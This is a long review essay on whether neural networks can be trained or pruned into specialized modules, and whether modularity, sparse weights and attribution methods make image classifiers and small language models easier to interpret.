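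Modules are most useful when they let a network learn from fewer examples. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for linear networks, which are simple enough for exact calculations. Its example has eight objects, one for each combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. Each object also has a unique marker. Some of the required outputs depend only on size, shape and colour, while others are unique to each object.

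The network codes each feature as 1 or −1, so a large red square and a small blue circle have opposite numbers. A linear network learns no more about the features from seeing both than from seeing one. Any three objects without an opposite pair are enough to learn how the features determine the outputs. Of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight objects, 32 contain no opposite pair, so three random objects are enough 57% of the time. Four are enough 91% of the time. The network has to see all eight objects to learn the outputs unique to each one.

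A network can produce the feature-based outputs from the features alone, or it can partly rely on the unique markers. Only the first approach works for new objects. Jarvis and colleagues showed that undivided networks do not learn this purely feature-based solution on any dataset of this kind, and that the patterns they learn mix the features with the markers. Modular networks can learn it, but only if their modules separate the two kinds of structure perfectly. The researchers report that the findings also hold for a convolutional network that labels handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

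In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied how the number of examples a network needs grows with the number of variables. Suppose an answer depends on six variables that can each take ten values, which gives a million combinations. An undivided network may need examples of many of them. If the answer is a sum of six parts that each depend on one variable, there are only ten values to learn for each part.

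Their theory, which treats networks as linear functions of their weights, predicts that an undivided network needs exponentially more examples as the number of variables grows, while a modular network on a task of the right form needs the same number of examples however many variables there are. Tasks with several images are therefore a better test than single digits, because placing two unrelated images together doubles the number of variables.

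The prediction assumes that each module receives the right part of the input, so Boopathy and colleagues developed a training rule to align a network's modules with the task's parts. They tested it on artificial wave functions and on Compositional CIFAR-10, an image task whose complexity they could adjust. The rule improved accuracy on new examples, including ones unlike those in training. The CIFAR-10 result is more relevant here because it suggests that the benefit of a good division extends from artificial functions to photographs, though it doesn't show that ordinary training would find the division.

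### Changing the goal

Researchers have also tried to encourage modules by changing the task during training. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon used random mutation and selection, instead of gradual weight adjustment, to evolve small networks that recognised patterns on an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. With a fixed goal, such as deciding whether there was an object on both the left and the right, the networks did not form separate modules. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks reportedly developed a module for each side, so only the final step had to change with the goal.

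*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. But the effect seems fragile in neural networks. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) notes that it appears only when goals change at certain rates, and can fail to appear in other types of network.

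One later attempt to repeat the retina experiment produced non-modular networks whether the goal was fixed or changing. Varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method didn't make them modular. The attempt used a simpler rule than the original for choosing which networks reproduced, which may explain the different result. But if changing goals produce modularity only under certain selection rules, they are a poor general explanation for it.

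The switching itself may be part of the problem. If the goal alternates between the same two options often enough, evolution may favour a network that is finely tuned to that switch, whether or not it is modular. Using many different goals that share the same subtasks would prevent this.

A small informal experiment tested that approach with pairs of MNIST digits, x and y. Some networks learned to predict x + y throughout. Others learned to predict ax + by, where a and b were random whole numbers that changed every ten passes through the data, and then finished with ten passes on x + y.

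The test replaced one digit and measured how much the network's activity changed relative to its overall size. In a network with separate parts, the activity of the units that process the other digit should stay the same. The average change was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with changing goals, about 20% less. This is promising, but it comes from about four successful runs of each kind, and some networks with changing goals failed to learn at all. It also isn't clear what a fully modular network would score.

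### Making connections costly

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that modularity could evolve under a fixed goal if connections had a cost. They evolved networks on the same retina task, selecting some for accuracy alone and others for both accuracy and short connections. They ran 50 trials of each kind for 25,000 generations.

| Result | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
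|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different groups | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Separate units that solve the left and right subtasks perfectly | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |

The last two rows are the most informative because they compare the groups with the known parts of the task. In this comparison, the connection cost often produced the expected division, but not always.

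Clune and colleagues also searched for the most accurate network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found perfect networks throughout the range, including many that were not modular, so selecting for accuracy alone would not favor modularity. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, modularity increased as cost fell.

The modular networks also adapted faster. When the goal changed from "left and right" to "left or right", networks that had evolved with a connection cost typically needed 3 generations to solve the new task, compared with 65 for networks that had evolved without one. When the goal changed from "or" to "and", they needed 12 generations instead of about 220.

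In the most important control, networks had to decide whether any four of the eight pixels were on, a task without separate parts. The connection cost still increased modularity, though the scores were lower than on the retina task. A high modularity score can therefore come from the connection cost alone, so researchers need to check whether the modules match the subtasks.

### A sparsity penalty on several tasks at once

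Modern networks learn by gradient descent rather than evolution, but a penalty on the weights can play a similar role to a connection cost. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks to perform five calculations on the same pair of numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each calculation had its own outputs. The networks had three hidden layers of 300 units and no built-in modules.

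The researchers removed each weight in turn and measured how much each output changed. For each calculation, they then kept roughly a quarter of the weights in each layer, choosing the most important ones, and removed the rest. With an L1 penalty, which favours weights of exactly zero, the remaining network performed that calculation well and the others less well. An L2 penalty, which mainly shrinks weights, gave larger and less specialized sets of weights.

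They also scored how strongly each weight's influence was concentrated on a single calculation. Without a penalty, the median scores for the three hidden layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. With a strong L1 penalty, the score for the last hidden layer reached 0.88, while the first layer remained much less specialized. The first layer's lower specialization makes sense when calculations use the same inputs, because early layers can extract information that all of them need.

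The same method worked on pairs of MNIST digits. Weights selected for one calculation preserved that calculation better than they preserved the others. This is the closest of these results to image classification, but it doesn't show separate modules for reading the two digits, because Shi and colleagues looked for separate calculations, all of which used the same pair of images.

The researchers could also recombine some of the selected parts without retraining. They passed the output of the part for a + b, together with a, to the part for multiplication, which gave a(a + b). They also calculated a² and ab separately and added the results. With a strong penalty, both routes matched or exceeded the original network's accuracy on a(a + b). Recombination is stronger evidence for a reusable function than an ablation, because the part still works in a different arrangement. But the researchers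 chose the route and converted each intermediate result into the right input format, so the network didn't learn to combine the parts by itself.

The separation was also only partial. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy as the proportion of correct binary digits, so guessing gets roughly half right. In a further experiment, they made one calculation count five times as much as usual in training. In the more specialized of these networks, the selected weights' relative accuracy was only 16 to 19 percentage points higher on their own calculation than on the others.

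The separate outputs probably helped too, because a penalty on connections encourages units near the end of the network to serve only one set of outputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they specified the boundaries between the calculations in advance, and that it is unclear whether the method would work when a task's parts are only implicit.

L1 had looked much worse in Filan and colleagues' experiments on ordinary image classification, where none of the fully connected networks trained with it passed the shuffle test. Both the tasks and the measures differ, however. A network with a few strong weights may have no clear groups and still use different weights for different functions.

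Other penalties can also encourage separation. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) notes that gradient descent tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular. Its penalty, which imitates the effect of noisy neurons, reduced overall activity, made units more selective about their inputs and led networks to modular solutions.

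### What a task needs besides parts

A failure to find modules is informative only if the correct answer depends on every part of the task. The parts should also vary independently, or the network can use one to predict another. If the aim is to find modules with different functions, the parts need to require different computations, because a network may learn the same computation separately for each set of inputs. If the parts need to exchange a lot of information, separate modules may not be a good solution.

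The network needs enough capacity to solve the whole task and something that encourages it to keep the parts separate. This can be a limit on module size, a connection penalty or a sparsity penalty, though separate inputs and outputs were enough in the double-addition task. If engineers build in the modules, training also has to match them to the task's parts, and it often fails to do so.

Adding two random MNIST digits meets several of these conditions. Both digits are necessary, they vary independently, and each reader needs to pass on only its digit's identity, which takes about 3.3 bits. But both digits require the same computation, and ordinary training doesn't penalise extra connections between the readers. If a network trained on this task were tangled, that would show that building a task from separate parts isn't enough to produce modules, but not that networks can't form them.

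## Does modularity make a vision network easier to interpret, and does the result hold for larger models?

Researchers who want modular networks usually assume that if a network's weights separate into groups, each group will do its own job, and that people can more easily understand a network whose parts have their own jobs. Either assumption could be wrong, so researchers have tested them by using pruning or changes to training to make networks more modular, then checking what else changed.

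### Rewarding weights that stay inside a group

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, trained networks to be modular from the start. (They later renamed the study *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*.) They cut a layer into equal groups before training and rewarded the network for a high inside share, the fraction of the layer's squared weight that lies within groups:

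training loss = prediction error − λ × inside share

A network can lower this loss by making fewer mistakes or by shrinking the weights between groups. The researchers set λ, which controls how much modularity counts in the loss, to 40. Starting from groups found by a clustering algorithm gave no lasting advantage over arbitrary groups.

Researchers extracted a circuit for each CIFAR-10 class by repeatedly removing connections that didn't contribute to the network's answers. The circuits in ordinary networks had 61% more parameters on average than those in modular networks. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connected one group to another, so the modularity penalty can't have shrunk the circuits just by deleting those weights. It must also have changed how the network used its remaining weights.

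Groups in the modular networks were no more specialized than groups in ordinary networks. The researchers measured accuracy on each class with a single group switched off, and again with only that group switched on. Groups in both kinds of network favoured particular classes.

The researchers' conclusion changed as they revised the study. In the first version's abstract, they called the method a promising way to train more interpretable networks, and in the introduction they pointed to modules that specialized in different CIFAR-10 classes. By the third version, they had concluded that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They still reported smaller circuits but no longer claimed that modular training adds specialization.

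Tests on larger models gave little evidence that modularity makes a network easier to interpret. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, OpenAI's early language model, to keep its weights inside four groups. In the modular version, usually only one or two groups could predict a given piece of text on their own, while in the ordinary version three or four often could. The groups were therefore less interchangeable, but they didn't necessarily handle different kinds of text. In a related test, no single group in the modular model could predict about 80% of the examples. The researchers also trained a version of Google's Gemma on chemistry questions sorted by topic. Its groups didn't specialize by topic, and the model performed worse than one trained without the reward for modularity.

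There is also a theoretical reason to expect simpler computation in a modular network. In networks that turn negative values into zero, each unit is either on or off for a given image. Twenty units have 1,048,576 possible on-off patterns, while two separate groups of ten have only 1,024 each. But this reduction helps only if researchers can study each group separately. If the next layer combines the two groups, all 1,048,576 combinations can still occur.

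### Charging for long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, used a method that doesn't require choosing groups in advance. Their brain-inspired modular training gives every unit a position in space and charges each connection for its length:

cost of a connection = λ × distance × absolute weight

A weight of 2 across a distance of 3 adds as much to the penalty as a weight of 6 across a distance of 1, so strongly connected units should end up close together. Gradual weight changes can leave a long connection in place, so the method also swaps the positions of two units in a layer whenever this lowers the total penalty. A swap doesn't change what the network computes. The penalty resembles the connection cost that Clune and colleagues used in evolved networks, but it works with ordinary gradient descent.

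The method found the correct parts of a task where they were already known. The network had to calculate one quantity from x1 and x3 and another from x2 and x4, and it split into two separate networks, one for each pair of inputs.

On MNIST, accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%. Liu and colleagues drew the trained network with thicker lines for stronger weights and saw that connections from pixels near the border, which are always blank, had disappeared. The output units for 1 and 7 had moved next to each other, probably because the digits look alike. Most weights in the middle layer were negative, which suggested to the researchers that the network works partly by detecting that a pattern is absent. These observations make the network easier to describe, but none identifies a module with a distinct function.

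Another of their experiments shows that a clear drawing of a network can mislead. They trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. The drawing showed three parallel modules that looked as if they could be studied separately, but removing one lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. The researchers compare this to voting, because the network needs all three modules to produce its answer. Studying one module alone would show how it represents numbers but not how the network gets the correct result.

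The drawings also depend on chance. Adding random noise of about one part in a million to the starting weights noticeably changed the connections in the later layers, though the modules mostly stayed in place. Different random starts gave different numbers of modules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only problems small enough that the whole network is easy to draw, and that it is unclear whether the method works on larger ones.

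### Making modules compete for images

Rossigneux and Haroun made groups of units compete for images instead of changing the weights directly. In their main experiment, they divided a layer of 512 units into four modules. For each image, the network kept the most active module on and set the other three to zero. It did not use the labels to choose the module. Training rewarded the network for having a clear winner on each image and for using all four modules about equally often.

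The paper measures specialization by how much the winning module reveals about an image's class. With four modules, the score ranges from 0 to about 1.39. The paper compares its method with ordinary training and with the method of Golechha and colleagues on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training method | Accuracy | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 47.8% | 0.11 |
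| CIFAR-100 | Reward for weights inside groups | 49.0% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Competing modules | 48.9% | 0.49 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Reward for weights inside groups | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.65 |

Rewarding modular weights hardly raised the score, which agrees with the later conclusion of Golechha and colleagues. Competition raised the score a lot and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. It also led the modules to group related classes, with two classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, going to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance.

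The low scores for ordinary networks don't rule out specialized parts. An ordinary layer has no modules, so the "winner" is just the most active of four arbitrary blocks of units. The scores show that these blocks aren't specialized, but other parts of the network could be.

An ablation test gave a less impressive result. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each ImageNet class to the module that won most often for it. They then removed each module and measured how much accuracy fell on the classes assigned to it and on the rest. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

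| Hidden layer | Training method | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Second | Reward for weights inside groups | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Second | Competing modules | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Third | Reward for weights inside groups | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Third | Competing modules | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

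In the second layer, the information score was about 18 times as high with competition as without it, but the difference in damage was almost the same. Competition clearly made the damage more selective only in the third layer.

The large differences in the networks rewarded for modular weights are hard to interpret, because most of the classes were assigned to one or two modules. If one module matters most to every class and is assigned most of them, removing it will do a lot of damage to its assigned classes even though it isn't specialized. The classes were also divided somewhat unevenly among the arbitrary blocks in the ordinary network, so their score may be inflated too. The competing modules' result is the most trustworthy of the three, because the classes were divided almost equally among them.

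Competition also produced specialized modules in other kinds of network. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the information score rose from 0.07 to 1.12 while accuracy fell by less than half a point. In the convolutional network ResNet-18, the competing modules scored 1.07 and accuracy rose slightly. These results are the best evidence that training can produce specialized modules on images harder than MNIST or CIFAR-10. But Rossigneux and Haroun modularized at most three layers, which they acknowledge isn't enough to recover complete circuits. They also didn't test whether anyone could explain what a module computes, beyond which classes it handles.

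### Pruning a large vision transformer

Pruning takes less compute than training a modular network from scratch because it starts from a trained network, and it had already made the weights of small fully connected networks more modular. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning makes DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, both more modular and easier to interpret. Its evaluation, IMPACT, compares networks by their weights, single units, sparse autoencoder features, circuits and attribution maps.

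The main pruning method, Wanda, removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input activity. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and then briefly trained the network again (finetuning) to recover some of its accuracy.

To measure modularity, Zhang divided the units in each of the network's 12 fully connected blocks into 12 groups. The modularity gap is the average n-cut of shuffled copies of the weights minus the n-cut of the real weights, so a larger gap means more modular weights.

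| | Original | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Size of a class circuit (share of all nodes) | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Weights in a class circuit (share of surviving weights) | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The gap doubled and then nearly doubled again. Still, with 12 groups, a gap of 0.54 means that the share of a typical group's connection weight that leaves the group is only about 4.5 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies. Much of the increase came from which weights survived pruning rather than how strong they were. When the shuffles kept the surviving connections in place, the gap at 70% was only 0.33. Pruning also roughly doubled the share of groups that contained less than 1% of a block's units, and groups that small can make an n-cut misleadingly low.

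Pruning didn't make the class circuits simpler. A class circuit is a set of nodes that can reproduce the network's decision about whether an image belongs to one class, such as American alligator, when every other node is fixed at its average activity. The nodes are points in the network where activity can be switched off, including single units in the fully connected layers and parts of the attention mechanism. A typical circuit in the original network has about 11,000 of the 74,160 nodes, which is too many for a person to study.

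The circuits had about a third as many weights after 70% pruning and a ninth as many after 90%. But pruning had removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits contained a slightly larger share of the remaining weights than they had of the original ones. The circuits also overlapped at least as much as before. Nodes that appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits made up 2.7% of all nodes in the original network and 3.1% after 90% pruning.

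### Comparing circuits fairly

Such small differences in circuit size could easily come from the method, so much of the study is about making the comparison fair.

Because finetuning changes a network even without pruning, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same finetuning as the pruned network. In the copy's last block, the units that mattered most to a class became worse at distinguishing it from other classes. Their average score fell from 0.853 to 0.773, where 0.5 is chance. The 70% pruned network scored 0.791, which is below the original network but above the finetuned copy, so pruning left the units slightly more specialized than finetuning alone did. Finetuning also enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and 70% pruning added another 0.58 points.

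Circuits also have to reproduce their networks equally well, because a circuit can always be made smaller by allowing more mistakes. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this. If a network assigns 10 of 100 images to a class, a circuit that always outputs "no" agrees with it on 90 of them. Zhang instead used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and gives this circuit a score of zero. For each class, Zhang took the lowest kappa of any circuit as the standard and trimmed the other circuits until they just met it. For the alligator class, this reduced the original network's circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

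The third problem comes from LayerNorm, an operation in transformers that rescales activity to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each contribute one unit of evidence for "alligator". If a researcher switches off eight of them and most other activity, LayerNorm may multiply what is left by five, so the remaining two nodes appear to provide all ten units. Zhang added a clamp that stops LayerNorm from amplifying activity more than it does in the full network.

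The clamp affected the result. In a test on 20 classes, circuits in the pruned networks were 0.8 and 0.3 percentage points larger than in the original network when the clamp was used, and 0.2 and 2.3 points smaller when it wasn't. Neither decrease was statistically clear, nor was the 0.3-point increase. The clamp is a reasonable correction for a known distortion, but because circuits grew slightly only when it was used, that growth is less certain than the finding that they did not clearly shrink. Zhang found no clear reduction in any other setting either, including tests on a second vision transformer, DeiT-B.

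Some apparent improvements at other levels also disappeared under closer examination. One test of an attribution map deletes the pixels it marks as important and measures how fast the network loses confidence. Pruned networks lost confidence faster, which would normally mean better maps, but they also lost it faster when the pixels were deleted in random order, because they had become fragile. The advantage of the maps over random deletion fell from 0.18 in the original network to 0.01 after 90% pruning.

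### Do the circuits contain what the network needs?

The size of the circuits matters only if the network relies on them to recognise classes. To test whether it does, Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without finetuning, which badly damaged the network's recognition of some classes. For each class, Zhang then restored only pruned weights inside the circuit found in the original network, about 4% of the weights in the main layers.

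Restoring the weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the log probability the network gave the correct class, summed over 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%, as did restoring weights outside the circuit that the pruning method had rated similarly. Pruning cut accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the alligator circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

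Choosing weights by their importance on images of a circuit's class undid only 65% of the damage, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that a circuit just contains the weights most active on those images. The result was weaker but still held for DeiT-B and for a different pruning method, with about 80% of the damage undone in each case.

This is good evidence that the circuits in the original network contain what each class depends on. The pruned networks' circuits lack this evidence, because Zhang tested restoration only with circuits from the original network. The evidence also doesn't show that the circuits are minimal. Two searches on the same network, with the images in the same order, found circuits of similar size that shared only about two-thirds of their combined nodes, so the size of a class circuit is more reliable than the list of nodes in it.

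### Language models trained with few connections

Language models with sparse weights have had much simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

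They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

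The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, so it can be explained completely, which nobody could do for a circuit with 11,000 nodes. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.

The comparison with Zhang's result is less direct than it seems, because Gao and colleagues counted connections. The circuits in pruned vision transformers also had far fewer connections, but no fewer nodes. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers behind the language models remarks that sparse weights naturally imply sparse circuits if units and channels count as the features. Some of the 16-fold reduction may therefore come from the whole model having few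 connections. The quotation-mark circuit is more convincing, because it has few nodes and the researchers could say what those nodes do.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, and that this isn't true of ordinary models.

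Training this way takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This method could eventually let researchers study large models through sparse ones, but Gao and colleagues have so far tried it only on small models and two simple tasks.

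### A small circuit can be the wrong explanation

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the language-model experiment on three English tasks. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two tasks and a less consistent advantage on the third. But several tests suggested that the circuits were unfaithful, meaning that they didn't work the way the models themselves do.

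In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a male name and "when" after one opening with a female name. The model was unlikely to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. The search can therefore produce a behaviour that the full model never had by choosing which nodes to remove.

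In another test, a sentence mentioned two people, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. That shortcut gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it didn't rely on the shortcut, but many of the circuits did, and they almost always got these sentences wrong.

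Some nodes also changed roles. One was active for male names in the full model but responded to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit, so anyone labelling it from the circuit would have mislabelled it.

These results depend partly on how Drori removed nodes. Gao and colleagues fixed removed nodes at their average activity, while Drori set them to zero. This gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. LayerNorm also helped circuits do well on the task without being faithful to the model, though preventing this improved only one of two models. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

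A commenter on Drori's post points out that, in a large network, the search can remove several important nodes whose effects cancel out, so the answer stays correct even though the computation has changed. The commenter suggests testing the circuit by removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside it, since a faithful circuit should keep working whichever of them are missing.

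Zhang found a similar problem in vision transformers. When the search had to match labels instead of the network's own decisions, it could find circuits that assigned images of an unrelated class to the target class, with about 93% accuracy on new images. The main comparison therefore uses the network's own decisions. This problem also makes the restoration test valuable, because that test puts weights back into a damaged network, so a circuit can't pass just by removing the right parts of the network.

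### Does it matter when the weights disappear?

Zhang offers a hypothesis for why sparse training gives smaller circuits and pruning doesn't. If training forces most weights to zero, the network has to organise its computation around the few that remain. Pruning removes weights only after the network has been trained without that limit. It also ranks weights without regard to class, so nothing in the method favours separating the classes.

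The modular CIFAR-10 networks of Golechha and colleagues support this, since a change to training made their circuits smaller even though it directly affected very few connections. Like DeiT-III, these networks are image classifiers, but they are far smaller, and the researchers measured circuit size in parameters.

The language models differ from DeiT-III in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. They are sparser, with up to 99.9% of their weights at zero, compared with 70% or 90% in DeiT-III. Choosing between two quotation marks is also far simpler than distinguishing an alligator from 999 other kinds of object, so a circuit of 12 nodes may be too small to recognize an alligator, however the model is trained.

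Another result suggests that it may not matter whether a model is made sparse during training or afterward. As Zhang describes it, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) took trained language models that had not been trained to be sparse, rewrote their weights as products of sparse matrices, and found smaller circuits that were equally faithful. Zhang points out that this method creates new units, while pruning keeps the old ones. If the old units mix several signals, as in the networks of Saha and colleagues that separated two tasks only along directions, removing connections between those units won't separate the signals.

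Sparse training could therefore work by giving a network better units, and a good change of units after training might do the same. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. Applying the sparse rewriting to DeiT-III would be a useful second test. If both produced circuits with fewer nodes at equal accuracy, the choice of units would matter more than the timing. If only sparse training did, the hypothesis would be much stronger.

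### From specialized parts to understanding

The clearest finding is that modular weights don't necessarily produce specialized parts. Golechha and colleagues made the weights of small image classifiers and language models much more modular without making the groups within them more specialized. Zhang found that pruning raised modularity in a large vision transformer but left its class circuits as large and entangled as before. Béna and Goodman had already seen the same problem in networks with only two built-in modules, so size alone doesn't explain it.

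The assumption that specialized parts are easier to understand has had much less testing. In the best example, Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that decides whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause an error by raising the average, and that a very long list would cause one by diluting it. Both changes caused errors in the full model, and long lists also caused them in ordinary models of similar ability.

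The researchers understood the circuit well enough to predict mistakes they hadn't yet seen. But they chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. For image classifiers, the equivalent would be to study one of Rossigneux and Haroun's competing modules and predict which new photographs the network will get wrong. If people could do this better with a modular network than with an equally accurate ordinary one, modularity would have made the network easier to understand.

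## Do interpretation methods that work on simple images work on harder ones?

Interpretation methods tested on MNIST have very favourable conditions: a small network, ten classes and a bright object on an empty background. Whether a method that succeeds there will also work on photographs depends on which of these conditions it needs. Failure on MNIST is not conclusive evidence that a method will fail on harder images, because the empty background can also make it look worse than it would elsewhere.

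### Attribution maps that barely depend on the network

An attribution map should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by destroying what networks had learned and checking whether the maps changed.

In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize its training images with more than 95% accuracy but does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran the weight test on Inception-V3, an ImageNet network, and both tests on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

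Two methods passed, the plain gradient and GradCAM. The plain gradient measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the class score, and GradCAM highlights the regions of the last convolutional layer that raise the score. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, so they would look much the same for a working network and a broken one, which makes them useless for finding out what went wrong.

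Other methods gave mixed results. *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. *Integrated gradients* is similar but averages the gradient over copies of the image that range from black to full brightness. Even with many layers of Inception-V3 randomized, a person could still make out the bird in their maps. The maps also ranked pixels by absolute value in an order similar to that of the original maps. But when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as layers were randomized.

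### Why a digit on a black background is a weak test

In an MNIST image, the background pixels are zero, so gradient × input gives them a score of zero whatever the network has learned. Suppose 150 of the 784 pixels are equally bright and the rest are black. Two maps made from unrelated random gradients will both score the same 634 pixels as zero. If we ignore signs, the rank correlation between the maps is about 0.985, even though neither contains any information about a trained network. If we keep the signs, the correlation is about zero. Adebayo and colleagues found this effect particularly prominent on MNIST.

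The architecture of convolutional networks also favours outlines in gradient maps. Adebayo and colleagues showed why with a network that applies a single 3 by 3 filter, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it give a positive response. These are the same throughout a uniform region, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge they change, which changes the gradient. This happens even with random filter weights, so a gradient map can show outlines when the network has learned nothing.

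An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, can pass for an explanation on images of digits. Its output looks much like a good explanation because the strokes are the only thing in the picture and they determine the class. A photograph of a bird on a branch is a better test, since an edge detector will outline the branch as well as the bird. Photographs can still mislead people, though. Guided backpropagation failed on ImageNet as well as on the small datasets, and its ImageNet maps looked convincing but closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

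### Where the sanity checks stand now

Later work has weakened the case for rejecting a method just because it fails these randomization checks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared them with a test that blurs parts of an image and measures how the network's output changes. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient on the blurring test but much worse on the randomization test.

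They found two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that the randomization test favors noisy maps. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a common way to compare maps, includes a factor that falls to nearly zero when two image patches are uncorrelated. A method that outputs random dots will therefore seem to respond strongly when the weights are randomized. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass the test.

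The other reason is that randomizing the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should ignore the lake before and after randomization. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not change much either.

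The choice of images can also affect whether a method passes a sanity check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. When the label depended on an espresso, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, because their maps highlighted only the espresso in the trained network and looked clearly different in a network with random weights. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out, a failed check doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights in general, because the network's layout may be enough to produce a plausible map for that particular task.

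Researchers still use the checks in 2026, but more cautiously, and the result can depend on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps scored about 0.99 and 1.00 on two similarity measures, but only 0.45 to 0.56 on SSIM, after the last three layers of a VGG-16 were randomized. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the problems Binder and colleagues found. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a vision transformer on medical images, one map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after all the weights were randomized, but the overlap between the most important tenth of the image before and after was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have high cosine similarity even when they highlight different areas.

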